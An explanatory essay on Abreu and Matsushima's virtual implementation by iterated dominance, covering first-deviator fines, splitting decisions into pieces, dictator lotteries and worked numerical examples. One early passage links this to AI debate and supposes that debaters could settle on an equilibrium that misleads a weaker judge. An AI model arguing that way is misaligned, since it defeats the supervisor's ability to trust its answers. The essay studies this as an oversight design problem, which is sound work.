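# Virtual implementation by iterated dominance: small fines, random outcomes and their use in AI debate

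## Why a mechanism can have the right equilibrium and still fail

Virtual implementation by iterated dominance is a technique from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and designs a game to produce it. A designer who lacks the relevant facts sets up a game among people who have them. Self-interested players rule out moves that could never be their best choice, which leads them to almost exactly the outcome the designer would have picked with full knowledge. Abreu and Matsushima proved in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992) that, with three or more players and under weak conditions, such a game exists for any goal. People who supervise AI systems that know more than they do face a similar problem.

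A journal editor must accept or reject a paper that is either sound or flawed, and two reviewers know which. The *state* is the set of facts that determine what ought to happen, in this example whether the paper is sound or flawed. The *social choice function* is the editor's rule for what ought to happen in each state (accept if sound, reject if flawed). A *mechanism* specifies the messages each player may send and the outcome of every combination of messages, including payments where money is available. In the classical theory, surveyed in *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), the players' own preferences differ between states. Much of that theory also assumes *complete information*, which means that every player knows the state and knows that the others know it, and only the designer does not.

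Ideally, each player would have a message that is best whatever the others send, but designers usually can't arrange this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes, and voters may rank the outcomes in any order, then honest voting is always best for everyone only under a dictatorship. Designers therefore turned to a weaker prediction, the *Nash equilibrium*, which is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

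### Two reviewers and three equilibria

Suppose the editor pays each reviewer 1 if their reports agree and nothing if they conflict. The editor follows reports that agree and tosses a coin over reports that conflict. When the paper is in fact flawed, the reviewers face this game, with reviewer 1's payment listed first:

| | Reviewer 2 reports "flawed" | Reviewer 2 reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reports "flawed" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
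| Reviewer 1 reports "sound" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two truthful reports form an equilibrium, since a reviewer who alone switches to "sound" loses 1. So do two false reports, for the same reason, and the editor then publishes a bad paper. Another equilibrium uses *mixed strategies*, which choose among messages at random. If each reviewer tosses a fair coin to pick a report, either report earns 1/2 on average, so neither reviewer can do better by switching. The editor then decides correctly half the time.

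The editor's scheme achieves *partial implementation*, meaning that in each state at least one equilibrium gives the wanted outcome. *Full implementation* requires every solution to give it, where a "solution" is any play that the theory of behaviour in use allows, such as a Nash equilibrium. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) usefully describes full implementation as design for the worst case. Maskin and Sjostrom define it by requiring that the set of equilibrium outcomes match the set of wanted outcomes in each state. Their definition excludes a mechanism with no equilibria, which would otherwise qualify because it has no bad ones.

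More reviewers do not help. If there are three and the editor ignores a lone dissenter, no single reviewer can change the decision, so any consensus is an equilibrium, whether truthful or false.

The editor also cannot solve the problem by paying more for agreement on the truth, because payments can depend only on the reports. If agreement on "flawed" pays 2 and agreement on "sound" pays 1, the dishonest equilibrium pays more when the paper is sound. No other table of payments will work either. If the reviewers care only about money, they play the same game whether the paper is sound or flawed. The game therefore has the same equilibria in both states, and these cannot all lead to acceptance in one state and all to rejection in the other. Maskin and Sjostrom give the general result that a rule prescribing different outcomes in two states is implementable only if some player ranks some pair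 of outcomes differently in those states. If no player does, the designer needs an outside check on the facts.

The gap between partial and full implementation matters for *debate*, a protocol for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer unaided. AI systems argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, and training rewards each system according to the judge's verdict. In the terms above, the state is the set of facts that determine the right answer, the messages are the arguments, and the verdict determines both the outcome and the payments. The state affects the payoffs only through the judge, who can check some of the arguments. A proof that honest argument is an equilibrium of a debate establishes only partial implementation. The debate may have another equilibrium in which the judge reaches the wrong answer, and training might settle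 on that one.

### Deleting strategies that can never pay

One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never plays a strictly dominated strategy, so an analyst can cross it out. Other strategies may then become dominated in the smaller game that remains. *Iterated dominance* means repeating this step until no dominated strategy is left.

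*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) works through a three-by-three game. One player picks the row and receives the first number in the resulting cell; the other picks the column and receives the second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Centre | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top gives the row player more than Bottom in every column, and Middle gives the column player more than Right in every row, so we eliminate Bottom and Right. Top did not strictly dominate Centre at first because both gave 1 against Right. In the two remaining columns, Top gives 3 and 2 while Centre gives 2 and 1, so we eliminate Centre. The column player now faces only Top, against which Middle gives 1 and Left gives 0, so we eliminate Left. Only the combination of Top and Middle survives.

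The same procedure can solve the editor's problem. Suppose that only reviewer 1 earns an extra 2 for a true report. (An editor who does not know the truth needs some ingenuity to arrange this, but suppose the bonus is in place.) If reviewer 2 tells the truth, reviewer 1 now gets 3 for a true report and 0 for a false one. If reviewer 2 lies, reviewer 1 gets 2 for a true report and 1 for a false one. The false report is therefore strictly dominated for reviewer 1. After it is eliminated, reviewer 2 gets 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, which eliminates reviewer 2's false report too and removes both bad equilibria.

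In a finite game, the order of deletion does not affect which strategies survive, a result that *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) credits to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel in 1990. Deleting other players' strategies only removes situations in which a bad strategy might have done well, so a dominated strategy stays dominated. If the strategy that dominated it has also been deleted, then whatever dominated that one also dominates the original strategy. This chain must end because the game is finite.

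This guarantee does not extend to infinite games. Apt gives the example of players who each name a whole number and receive that number as payment. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one, so deleting all dominated strategies at once leaves nothing. It is equally legitimate to delete every number except 0, which leaves everyone naming 0, the worst choice available. Under *weak* dominance, where one strategy is never worse than another and sometimes better, the order of deletion can change the result even in finite games. Deletion can also remove a game's only equilibrium.

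If iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies in a finite game leaves a single strategy profile, that profile is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. So if this procedure leads to the correct outcome in every state, the mechanism also achieves full implementation in Nash equilibrium.

Each round of deletion requires another assumption about what the players believe. In Apt's example, the row player rules out Bottom because she is rational. She rules out Centre because she also believes the column player is rational, and so does not expect Right. To rule out Left, the column player must believe that the row player is rational and that she believes him to be rational. Game theorists cover every round by assuming *common knowledge of rationality*: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford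 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* states the resulting theorem with belief in place of knowledge. If players are rational and there is common belief in their rationality, they choose only strategies that survive iterated strict dominance.

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce defined a closely related procedure. They called a strategy *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated removal of strategies that are not a best response to any belief about the opponents' remaining choices. A strategy is not a best response to any belief exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it, so this procedure leaves the same strategies as repeatedly removing strictly dominated ones. With more than two players, this equivalence requires allowing a player to believe that the opponents' choices are correlated.

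Common belief in rationality does not by itself bring players to an equilibrium. In the editor's original game no strategy is dominated, so all four combinations of reports survive, including the two in which the reports conflict. Reviewer 1 may tell the truth expecting the truth, while reviewer 2 lies expecting a lie. Both are rational, but both have guessed wrong. A mechanism that leaves only one surviving combination avoids this because players can work out what the others will do, provided they have enough of those layers of belief to complete the deletions.

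Games of this kind are scarce. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) drew the players' rankings of payoffs at random and calculated how often repeatedly deleting strategies dominated by a pure strategy leaves a single combination. The probability is 3/4 for a two-by-two game. When one player has two strategies and the other has n, it falls roughly as 1.13/√n, and it falls faster when both players have more strategies. They note that this scarcity makes Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 theorem more remarkable, because it shows that a very large class of goals can be approximated using only these games.

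### Integer games and almost-right outcomes

Economists already knew how to build mechanisms whose equilibria were all good in theory. The standard construction is Eric Maskin's, circulated in 1977. As Maskin and Sjostrom present it, each of n players (at least three) announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n. If they all announce the same state and outcome, and that outcome is the wanted one for that state, the designer adopts it. If only one player dissents, that player gets a different outcome only if it would leave them no better off in the state the others announced. A player can therefore gain by dissenting only when the others agree on a false state. In every other case, the designer adds up the numbers, divides by n and uses the remainder to pick the player whose proposed outcome takes effect.

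That last rule, the *modulo game*, is meant to keep unwanted disagreements from being stable. Given the others' numbers, each player can choose a number that wins, so a disagreement is stable only if nobody who could win by changing their number wants a different outcome. For the same purpose, other mechanisms use an *integer game*, in which players name whole numbers with no upper limit and whoever names the highest gets the outcome they want.

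The integer game and the modulo game are both hard to take seriously as predictions of what people would do. When players want different things, the integer game eliminates bad equilibria because it has no equilibrium at all, since a player can always name a higher number than a rival's. Apt's game of naming a number for payment has the same defect. The modulo game is finite, but players may randomize. If all the others choose their numbers uniformly at random, every number gives a player the same chance of winning, so choosing at random is as good a reply as any. Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge that most of the literature checked only equilibria without randomization, and they show that the standard construction can have mixed equilibria with unwanted outcomes. Maskin's own repair handles mixed strategies by letting the players name any positive integer, which brings back the integer game.

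Abreu and Matsushima argued that this reliance compromised the whole literature on Nash implementation. Their own mechanisms are finite, allow for mixed strategies and, in their words, avoid "obviously suspicious features". Others have since tried different approaches. *Price & Choose* (2022) offers a bounded mechanism with monetary transfers in which players move in turn. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* presents a finite mechanism without integer games, but accepts some unwanted mixed equilibria on the grounds that they leave the players worse off than the wanted outcome would. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists implementation by finite, direct mechanisms for players with private information among the field's main unsolved problems.

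Full implementation in Nash equilibrium had a second drawback that fixing the integer game could not remove. It works only for *monotonic* rules. If a monotonic rule selects an outcome in one state, it must also select it in any other state where no player likes that outcome less relative to any alternative. When a social choice function can produce three or more outcomes and players may hold any strict ranking of them, it is monotonic only if it is dictatorial.

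*Virtual implementation* avoids the obstacle by giving up a little accuracy. A designer can virtually implement a social choice function if, for every ε greater than zero, there is a mechanism all of whose solutions give outcome probabilities within ε of the wanted ones. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) measures this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two lotteries assign to any set of outcomes. In the simplest case, the mechanism runs a lottery that gives the wanted outcome with probability 1 − ε and something else with probability ε. With ε at 0.01, the editor rejects a flawed paper 99 times in 100. The lottery causes the remaining error, even though the reviewers have done nothing wrong. ε limits how often the outcome is wrong but not how bad a wrong outcome can be, so a designer would have to keep ruinous outcomes out of the lottery.

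This small concession helps a great deal because lotteries let the designer adjust outcomes by tiny amounts. Suppose a player ranks acceptance above rejection in one state and below it in another, and the planned lottery gives both some probability. The designer can then offer to move a little probability from rejection to acceptance, and the player will take the offer only in the first state. Whenever a player ranks lotteries differently in two states, the designer can build a test like this close to the planned outcome, so monotonicity holds automatically. Matsushima in 1988, and Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, used this idea to show that with at least three players a designer can virtually implement, in Nash equilibrium, any rule that depends only on the players' rankings of lotteries. In 1992 Abreu and Matsushima replaced Nash equilibrium with iterated strict dominance.

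## Splitting a decision into pieces and fining the first deviation

The mechanism that Abreu and Matsushima built does two jobs: it gets the players to disclose the state, and it makes a small fine do the work of a large one. The second job is easier to follow by itself, in a setting where the designer already knows which outcome it wants but cannot choose for the players. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, supplied a game of this kind as part of an objection to the mechanism. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, later used it in a laboratory with these payoffs:

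| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses b | 0, 0 | 200, 200 |

Without intervention, the game has three equilibria: both players choose a, both choose b, or each chooses b with probability 1/3. Neither choice dominates the other, so iterated dominance eliminates neither.

The designer wants (a, a) even though both players do better at (b, b), which makes the game a hard test. A designer with no limit on fines could fine anyone who chose b more than 200, making a the better choice whatever the other player did. The device gets the same result with a much smaller fine.

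It changes the game in two ways. First, the players simultaneously submit lists of T choices instead of one choice each. Each position in the list is a *piece* of the decision, and the two choices in each piece together pay 1/T of the amounts in the table. Second, the designer imposes a *first-deviator fine* of F on the player who chooses b in the earliest piece, or on each player if both first choose b in the same piece. A player who never chooses b, or first chooses it in a later piece than the other player, pays no fine.

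Katok and colleagues give an example with ten pieces and a fine of 50. Player 1 submits ten b's, and player 2 submits one a followed by nine b's. The first piece is a mismatch and pays nothing, and the other nine pay each player 20, so both earn 180. Player 1 chose b first and pays the fine, which leaves 130, while player 2 keeps the full 180. If player 2 had also submitted ten b's, both would have paid the fine and ended with 150, which is 30 less than player 2 gets by starting with an a.

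### Eliminating b one piece at a time

Changing the first entry of any list from b to a doesn't affect the amount earned from matching on the last nine pieces. It can change only the fine and the amount earned from the first piece.

| | Opponent opens with a | Opponent opens with b |
|---|---|---|
| Open with b | earn 0, pay 50 | earn 20, pay 50 |
| Open with a | earn 10, pay 50 at worst | earn 0, pay nothing |
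| Advantage of opening with a | at least 10 | 30 |

If the opponent opens with b, a player who opens with a loses the 20 from matching but avoids the fine of 50, because only the opponent has then chosen b first. If the opponent opens with a, opening with b earns nothing and guarantees the fine, while opening with a earns 10. The player may still be fined for a b later in the list, but opening with b would have brought the same fine, so opening with a is better by at least 10. If the player avoids the fine altogether, it is better by 60.

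Opening with a is therefore better whatever the opponent does, so every list that opens with b is strictly dominated. The first round deletes these lists, which make up 512 of the 1,024 possible lists of ten choices.

The second round requires each player to believe that the other is rational and will therefore open with a. Given that belief, a list that begins a, b is worse than the list that begins a, a and is otherwise the same. If the opponent's second choice is b, choosing b earns 20 but triggers the fine of 50 for both players, while choosing a earns nothing and leaves the opponent to pay alone, so a is better by 30. If the opponent's second choice is a, choosing b earns nothing and triggers the fine, while choosing a earns 10 and at worst postpones the fine, so a is better by at least 10. The second round therefore deletes every list that begins a, b, and 256 remain.

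This argument about the second piece would have failed in the first round. An opponent who opened with b would already have incurred the fine, and a player who had opened with a could then match a second b and collect 20 at no risk. The fine discourages b in a given piece only if nobody has chosen b earlier, so the elimination has to start with the first piece and proceed through the list in order.

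Every later round works like the second. Suppose the first k − 1 rounds have left only lists that begin with k − 1 a's. Piece k is then the earliest piece where either player could be fined. If the other player chooses b in that piece, a player who chooses a instead of b avoids the fine of 50 and gives up 20. If the other player chooses a, the same switch gains at least 10. Round k therefore deletes every remaining list with b in piece k. After ten rounds each player has one list left, all a's, and both earn 100.

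The designer gets (a, a) with certainty. Random outcomes become necessary when the designer has to elicit a state it does not know. Sefton and Yavaş (1996) point out in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* that nobody pays the fine. The threat of it is enough, provided the players reason all the way to the end.

The players cannot reach this outcome in fewer rounds. Katok and colleagues show that every list opening with a survives the first round, because each one is the unique best reply to some list of the opponent's. If the opponent opens with b and then follows any pattern, the best reply is to open with a and copy the rest. In a five-piece game, for example, the list a, b, a, a, b survives the first round because it is the best reply to b, b, a, a, b. The same holds in each later round, so every round deletes exactly half of the remaining lists, and the number of rounds equals the number of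 pieces.

### How small the fine can be

With T pieces and a fine of F, matching the opponent's b in one piece is worth 200/T. Choosing a instead gives that up and avoids the fine, for a net gain of F − 200/T. If the opponent chooses a in that piece, choosing a as well gains at least 100/T, which is positive however small the fine. Only the first comparison can fail, so the elimination goes through when

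F > 200/T.

The fine multiplied by the number of pieces must exceed 200, the amount each player would earn from the outcome the designer wants to prevent.

| Fine | Fewest pieces that work | Value of matching a b in one piece |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 200 |
| 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 21 | about 9.52 |
| 1 | 201 | about 0.995 |

Four pieces are not quite enough for a fine of 50. Matching a b would be worth exactly 50, so the two choices would tie against an opponent who opened with b, and strict dominance does not allow ties. A fine of 1 needs at least 201 pieces, because 200 would produce the same tie.

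Splitting works because it reduces the temptation to deviate on each piece while leaving the fine at full size. A player who moves the first b one piece later gives up only 1/T of the 200, but that move can decide whether the player pays the whole fine. Sefton and Yavaş state that an arbitrarily small fine is enough if the number of pieces is large enough. They report that Glazer and Rosenthal, and Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, both discussed a version with 100 pieces. With 100 pieces and the payoffs used here, any fine above 2 would be enough.

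A fine of 50 has no such effect on the original, unsplit game. If both players choose b, each keeps 150 after the fine, and a player who switches to a gets nothing, so (b, b) is still an equilibrium. Splitting the decision without a fine has no such effect either, because the best reply to any list is then to copy it.

Copying also remains the best reply when the fine is positive but too small for the number of pieces. Sefton and Yavaş tested such a case with larger payoffs. Each player earned 480 if they coordinated on the unwanted choice, with the decision split into four pieces and a fine of 90. Matching the unwanted choice in one piece was worth 120, so a player gained by matching it and paying the fine. Any list is therefore an equilibrium if both players submit it, and the designer wants only one of the sixteen possible lists. With eight pieces, the value of a match falls to 60, and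 the same fine of 90 leaves only the wanted list as an equilibrium.

When the fine is small, the players have little reason to take any single step. With a fine of 1 and 201 pieces, the advantage of choosing a against an opponent's b is about 0.005. More pieces would increase that advantage, but they would also reduce the 100/T that a player is sure to gain against an opponent's a. A player can count on gaining only the smaller of these two amounts at every step. That smaller amount is largest when T is 300/F, where both amounts equal a third of the fine. With a fine of 50, six pieces are therefore best on this measure and guarantee an advantage of about 16.7 at each step, compared with 10 for ten pieces.

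The designer needs only an upper limit on what the players could earn from the unwanted outcome, not the exact payoffs, because adding pieces never violates the condition. The same device can produce the better outcome, (b, b), if the designer instead fines the first player to choose a. Matching an opponent's a is worth only 100/T, so a fine of 50 would need three pieces.

Points are easy to divide by ten, but many decisions are not. A journal, for example, cannot publish a tenth of a paper. The designer can split such a decision by lottery. It collects ten reports from each player, draws one position at random and acts only on the reports in that position. Each position has a one-in-ten chance of determining the whole decision. For players who judge a gamble by its average payoff, the calculation is the same as before. The fine still depends on the full lists, including the nine positions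 not drawn.

### Why only the first deviator pays

Splitting the decision gains the designer nothing if everyone who chooses b is fined, whoever did so first, though that rule may seem fairer. Suppose each player pays 50 for submitting a list that contains any b. If both submit ten b's, each ends with 150. A player who changes the first b to an a loses 20 and saves nothing, because the other nine b's still incur the fine. The only way to avoid it is to submit ten a's, which earn nothing against an opponent who always chooses b. So both players keep choosing b. For this rule to work, the fine would have to exceed 200, just as in the unsplit game.

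The designer could instead charge a separate fine for every b. With ten pieces, a fine of slightly more than 20 makes b worse than a in every piece, whatever the opponent does. One round of elimination then leaves only the list of ten a's, so the players need not reason about each other. But a player who chooses b throughout would owe more than 200 in total, which again exceeds the whole stake, and using more pieces would not reduce that total.

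The first-deviator rule needs only a single fine of 50 because the same fine can deter b in each piece in turn. Once everyone expects a in the first piece, no one is expected to incur the fine there, so it can deter b in the second, and so on down the list. Using a single fine requires more rounds of reasoning, because it deters b in piece k only if the players have already ruled out b in every earlier piece.

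The rule for ties is just as necessary. If players who first chose b in the same piece paid nothing, two players who each submitted ten b's would earn 200 each, and one who chose a in the first piece instead would lose 20 without avoiding a fine. The designer could instead fine one of the tied players at random. A player who matched an opponent's first b would then expect to pay only half the fine, so the condition would become F > 400/T, and a fine of 50 would need at least nine pieces instead of five.

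The players must also submit their lists without seeing each other's choices. Suppose they chose in turn, in full view, under the same first-deviator fine. Player 1 could open with b and accept the loss of 50. Player 2 would avoid the tie by answering with a. After that, no fine would remain to deter either player, so both could choose b in the other nine pieces, which is the outcome the designer wanted to prevent. Player 1 would finish with 130, more than the 100 from choosing a throughout.

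Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry's version for players who move in turn therefore reverses the rule and fines whoever chooses b last. Katok and colleagues explain the reasoning, which starts from the end of the list. Player 2, who moves last, knows that choosing b there would certainly incur the fine. If player 1 has just chosen b, choosing a costs player 2 the 20 from matching but leaves player 1 to pay the fine of 50. If player 1 has just chosen a, choosing a earns player 2 10 and may also avoid the fine. Player 2 therefore ends with a. Player 1 foresees this and also chooses a in the final piece, and the same argument applies to each earlier piece, back to the first. The condition is again F > 200/T.

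Matsushima (2000), in *Small Verifiability in Long-Term Relationships*, applies the last-deviator rule to partners who repeat a game many times, see each other's actions and sign a contract at the start. A court can verify what happened only with some small probability, and each partner can afford only a limited fine. The contract fines only the last partner to depart from the agreed plan. Matsushima shows that if the fine times the probability of verification exceeds the most anyone could gain in a single period, the agreed plan is the only one that survives this kind of backward elimination. The fine can be far smaller than the total at stake over the whole relationship.

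The same multiplication applies to the ten-piece game if the designer can enforce the fine only some of the time. With a one-in-two chance of enforcement, a fine of 50 has an expected cost of 25, which still exceeds the temptation of 20. With a one-in-three chance, the expected cost falls to about 16.7, so ten pieces are no longer enough, but thirteen would be.

### When one piece matters more than the rest

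The condition F > 200/T assumes that all pieces have equal weight. If the weights differ, the fine has to exceed the gain from deviating on the heaviest piece, and adding more light pieces does not reduce the fine needed.

Suppose there are ten pieces and a fine of 50, but one piece has half the weight in the decision and the other nine split the rest equally. Matching an opponent's b in a light piece is worth about 11, so the fine deters it. Matching it in the heavy piece is worth 100, so a player who expects b there does better to match it and pay the fine. Elimination removes b from the light pieces that come before the heavy one, then stops. The game then has an equilibrium in which both players choose a in every piece before the heavy one and b from the heavy one onward.

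If the heavy piece comes first, players choose b on every piece in that equilibrium. Putting it last protects the nine light pieces, but half the decision can still go the wrong way. The designer could charge more than 100 to a player whose first b falls in the heavy piece, but then the fine would no longer be small. It would be better to divide the heavy piece into nine equal parts. That would make eighteen pieces, each with a temptation of about 11, and a fine of 50 would again be enough.

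## The full mechanism: random outcomes that make reports truthful

In the game just described, the designer knew which choice to fine. A designer who does not know the state cannot tell which choice to fine, so Abreu and Matsushima use the players' own reports as the standard. Each player first makes a report and does best by making it truthful. The designer then fines the first player whose later reports differ from those opening reports.

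A state in this theory is a complete list of the players' preferences, and each player's own entry is that player's *type*. Under complete information every player knows every type, but each player's opening report covers only their own. The designer can give players a reason to report their own preferences honestly by letting those reports affect the outcome. There is no equally direct way to reward honesty about someone else's preferences.

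### Building a dictator lottery

A *dictator lottery* is an outcome, often a random one, that depends on only one player's report. The designer builds it so that that player does strictly best by reporting truthfully.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) gives an easy example, a small market used to simulate traders who learn by trial and error. A seller has one object, which is worth either 20 or 12 to the buyer and costs the seller either 8 or 2 to supply. Both traders know the value and the cost. The designer wants the object to sell for 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and for 10 in the other three states.

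If the buyer is dictator and reports a value of 20, the buyer gets the object at a price of 15. If the buyer reports 12, there is no trade. If the seller is dictator and reports a cost of 2, the seller supplies the object at a price of 4. If the seller reports 8, there is no trade.

| True type | Payoff from the true report | Payoff from the false report | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
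| Buyer, value 12 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Seller, cost 8 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Seller, cost 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Lying costs at least 2. Each "lottery" here is a fixed price between the player's two possible valuations, with no chance involved, and any other price between them would also work. Prices of 16 and 5 would do slightly better, raising the minimum cost of lying to 3.

Random outcomes help the designer tell two types of player apart when both types rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose there are three outcomes, and both types get 10 from the best and 0 from the worst. The middle one is worth 6 to the first type and 2 to the second. Both types would make the same choice between any two of these outcomes. But the designer can instead offer a choice between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst, which is worth 5 to both types. The first type prefers the middle outcome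 by 1, and the second prefers the toss by 3.

For a player with many possible types, the designer can prepare one such choice for every pair of types, then draw one at random and select the option that the reported type would prefer. A true report gets the player's preferred option in every choice, so a false report never does better, and it does strictly worse in the choice that separates the true type from the reported one. The incentive to report truthfully gets weaker as the number of types grows, because the choice that separates any particular pair is drawn less often. Ten types make 45 pairs, so a lie that lowers the player's payoff by 1 in the only choice it affects might lower it by only 1/45 on average.

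Abreu and Matsushima proved that dictator lotteries exist whenever any two types of a player rank some lotteries differently and no type is indifferent among all outcomes. Both conditions are necessary, because two types with the same preferences over lotteries would always make the same choices, and a player who is indifferent among all outcomes loses nothing by lying. The journal editor's two reviewers care only about their payments, so they fail the first condition, and the editor cannot use a lottery to learn from them whether the paper is sound.

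### What the players send and what the designer does

There are n players, where n is at least three. Each submits K + 1 reports without seeing anyone else's. Players report their own type in the first and the whole state in each of the other K. The designer combines the n first reports into one description of the state, called the *reference report*.

The designer then selects the outcome at random:

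- With probability p for each player, that player is dictator, and the designer carries out the dictator lottery for the type in that player's first report.
- With the remaining probability, 1 − np, the designer draws one of the K positions in the lists of later reports. If all the players, or all but one, name the same state in that position, the designer adopts the outcome wanted in that state. Otherwise the designer adopts a fallback outcome fixed in advance.

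Each of the K positions therefore carries an equal share of the decision's weight. A social choice function specifies an outcome for every state, so the designer can announce the whole procedure without knowing which state is true.

In addition to choosing an outcome, the mechanism can fine players. The first-deviator fine, F, applies to the player whose later reports differ earliest from the reference report, or to each such player if several first differ at the same position. A much smaller fine, r, applies to every later report that differs from the reference report, and is used to break a tie that arises in the proof.

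The first reports affect only the dictator lotteries and the fines, not any of the K pieces, so a player cannot directly steer the main decision with a false first report.

The first reports may combine into a state that cannot occur. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two players whose preferences always change together. If only one of them lies, their reported types match no possible state. Every later report then differs from the reference. This does no harm in the 1992 design, because the first round of elimination removes all false first reports.

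### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are at least three players and finitely many states, and each player judges lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that any two types of the same player rank some lotteries differently, and that no type is indifferent among all outcomes. Abreu and Matsushima proved that, under these assumptions, for any social choice function and any ε above zero, there is a finite mechanism in which the strategies that survive iterated strict dominance always produce outcome probabilities within ε of those the function specifies.

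"Any social choice function" includes even rules that select the outcome every player ranks last, and the mechanism will still produce that outcome almost all the time.

The proof needs two more quantities. Let c be the smallest amount that any type loses by lying in its dictator lottery, and let D be the most that any player could gain if the outcome changed from one possible result of the pieces to another. The elimination works if

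pc > F + Kr and F > D/K.

The first condition makes the opening reports true. A player whose message has a false first report could correct that report and change nothing else. The correction gains the player at least c when the player is dictator, which is worth at least pc on average. It may also lead to fines, because later reports that agreed with the false reference may not agree with the corrected one. The player might then become the first deviator and pay F, and might also pay r on each of the K later reports. These fines total at most F + Kr, which is less than pc. The correction therefore leaves the player better off whatever the others do, so one round of deletion removes every message with a false first report.

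From then on, the reference report is the true state. The remaining rounds go through the K positions in order. Suppose that earlier rounds have left only messages that are truthful before position k. A player considering a lie in position k can compare it with telling the truth there, keeping the later positions unchanged. The table shows the effect of switching from the lie to the truth.

| | Another player also lies in position k | All the others tell the truth in position k |
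|---|---|---|
| Effect through the outcome | a loss of D/K at most | none |
| First-deviator fine | saves F | saves F, or postpones it |
| Per-report fine | saves r | saves r |
| Total gain | more than F − D/K | at least r |

In the first column, the other player becomes the earliest deviator and pays the fine, as in the game with lists of a's and b's. In the second, at least two other players agree on the true state, so the piece is decided correctly whatever this player reports. The player gains nothing by lying there, but may not avoid F by switching to the truth, because they may lie again later and pay it then. Without r, the two messages could give the same payoff, which strict dominance doesn't allow.

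Both totals are positive, so this round deletes every message with a lie in position k. After K + 1 rounds, each player has one message left, and it is truthful throughout. The designer then adopts the wanted outcome with probability 1 − np and a dictator lottery with probability np. Nobody pays a fine, and the mechanism is as accurate as required if np is at most ε.

A designer can do without r by accepting domination by a mixed strategy. The player randomizes over how many consecutive positions to correct, starting with k. Correcting only position k gets most of the probability, and longer corrections get rapidly less. If the others stay truthful for a while and then lie, one of these corrections reaches just far enough to leave them with the fine, and the player loses at most D/K by making it. If the others never lie, the longest correction avoids the fine and the player loses nothing.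 With suitable probabilities, the mixture beats the original lie in every case.

The later rounds need a true reference report, which the dictator lotteries provide. Any other device that made the first reports true would support the same elimination, as long as the incentive it created was larger than the fines.

### Why ε comes first and the number of pieces last

The designer has to choose the constants in order, starting with the tolerated error ε. This limits p, the probability that each player is dictator, and so fixes pc, the incentive behind the first reports. The designer then picks a fine F smaller than pc, and then a number of pieces K large enough that F exceeds D/K. The per-report fine comes last because its total over all K pieces must be less than pc − F.

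In the buyer and seller's market, c is 2. If each trader is dictator with probability 0.01, the incentive to report truthfully is at least 0.02, so a fine of 0.01 is below it. The largest gain, D, is 14, because a buyer who values the object at 20 gets 14 from trading at a price of 6 and nothing from not trading, and no other type can gain as much. The number of pieces must therefore exceed 14/0.01, or 1,400. With 1,401 pieces, the per-report fine must be below about 0.000007.

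The bound is slightly higher than necessary. The pieces decide the outcome only 98 percent of the time, so the largest gain from them is 13.72, and 1,373 pieces would be enough. A fine just below 0.02 would reduce the number to about 700.

These figures show how the constants fit together, but they don't make a complete mechanism for two players. The theorem requires at least three players, and the rules so far don't specify what happens when the buyer's and seller's reports conflict.

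More accuracy requires more pieces. The next table keeps the fine at half the incentive.

| Probability that each trader is dictator | Probability of a random outcome | Incentive for a true first report | Fine | Pieces must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 14,000 |

If the designer cuts the error to a tenth, the incentive also falls to a tenth. The fine has to shrink by the same factor, so the designer needs ten times as many pieces. Banerjee and colleagues count this as a drawback of the 1992 design, because the set of possible messages depends on how small the designer wants the error to be. The set is always finite but can be very large. With four possible states and 1,401 later reports, each trader has more than 10 to the power 843 messages to choose from.

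A designer who fixed the number of pieces first could not make the error as small as they liked. With 100 pieces, the bound requires a fine above 0.14. The incentive must then also exceed 0.14, so each trader must be dictator with probability above 0.07. The designer would use a random outcome more than 14 percent of the time.

The fine must stay below the incentive because otherwise a player could gain by lying in the reference report. Suppose the value is 20 and the cost is 2, so that the right price is 10, and the buyer plans to name the state with a price of 6 in every later report. Opening with a false value of 12 costs the buyer 0.05 on average, since the lie costs 5 when the buyer is dictator, which happens one time in a hundred. It also makes the reference report match the planned lies. If the first-deviator fine were 0.1, the buyer could save more in fines than the false opening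 report cost. The first-round comparison would then no longer rule out that report, and later rounds would have no true report to start from.

The incentive is also very small compared with the 4 that the buyer could gain from a lower price. The proof assumes that players respond to an expected loss of 0.02 as reliably as to a loss of 4. Someone who treats a one-in-a-hundred chance as zero has no reason to report truthfully.

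### What the third player does

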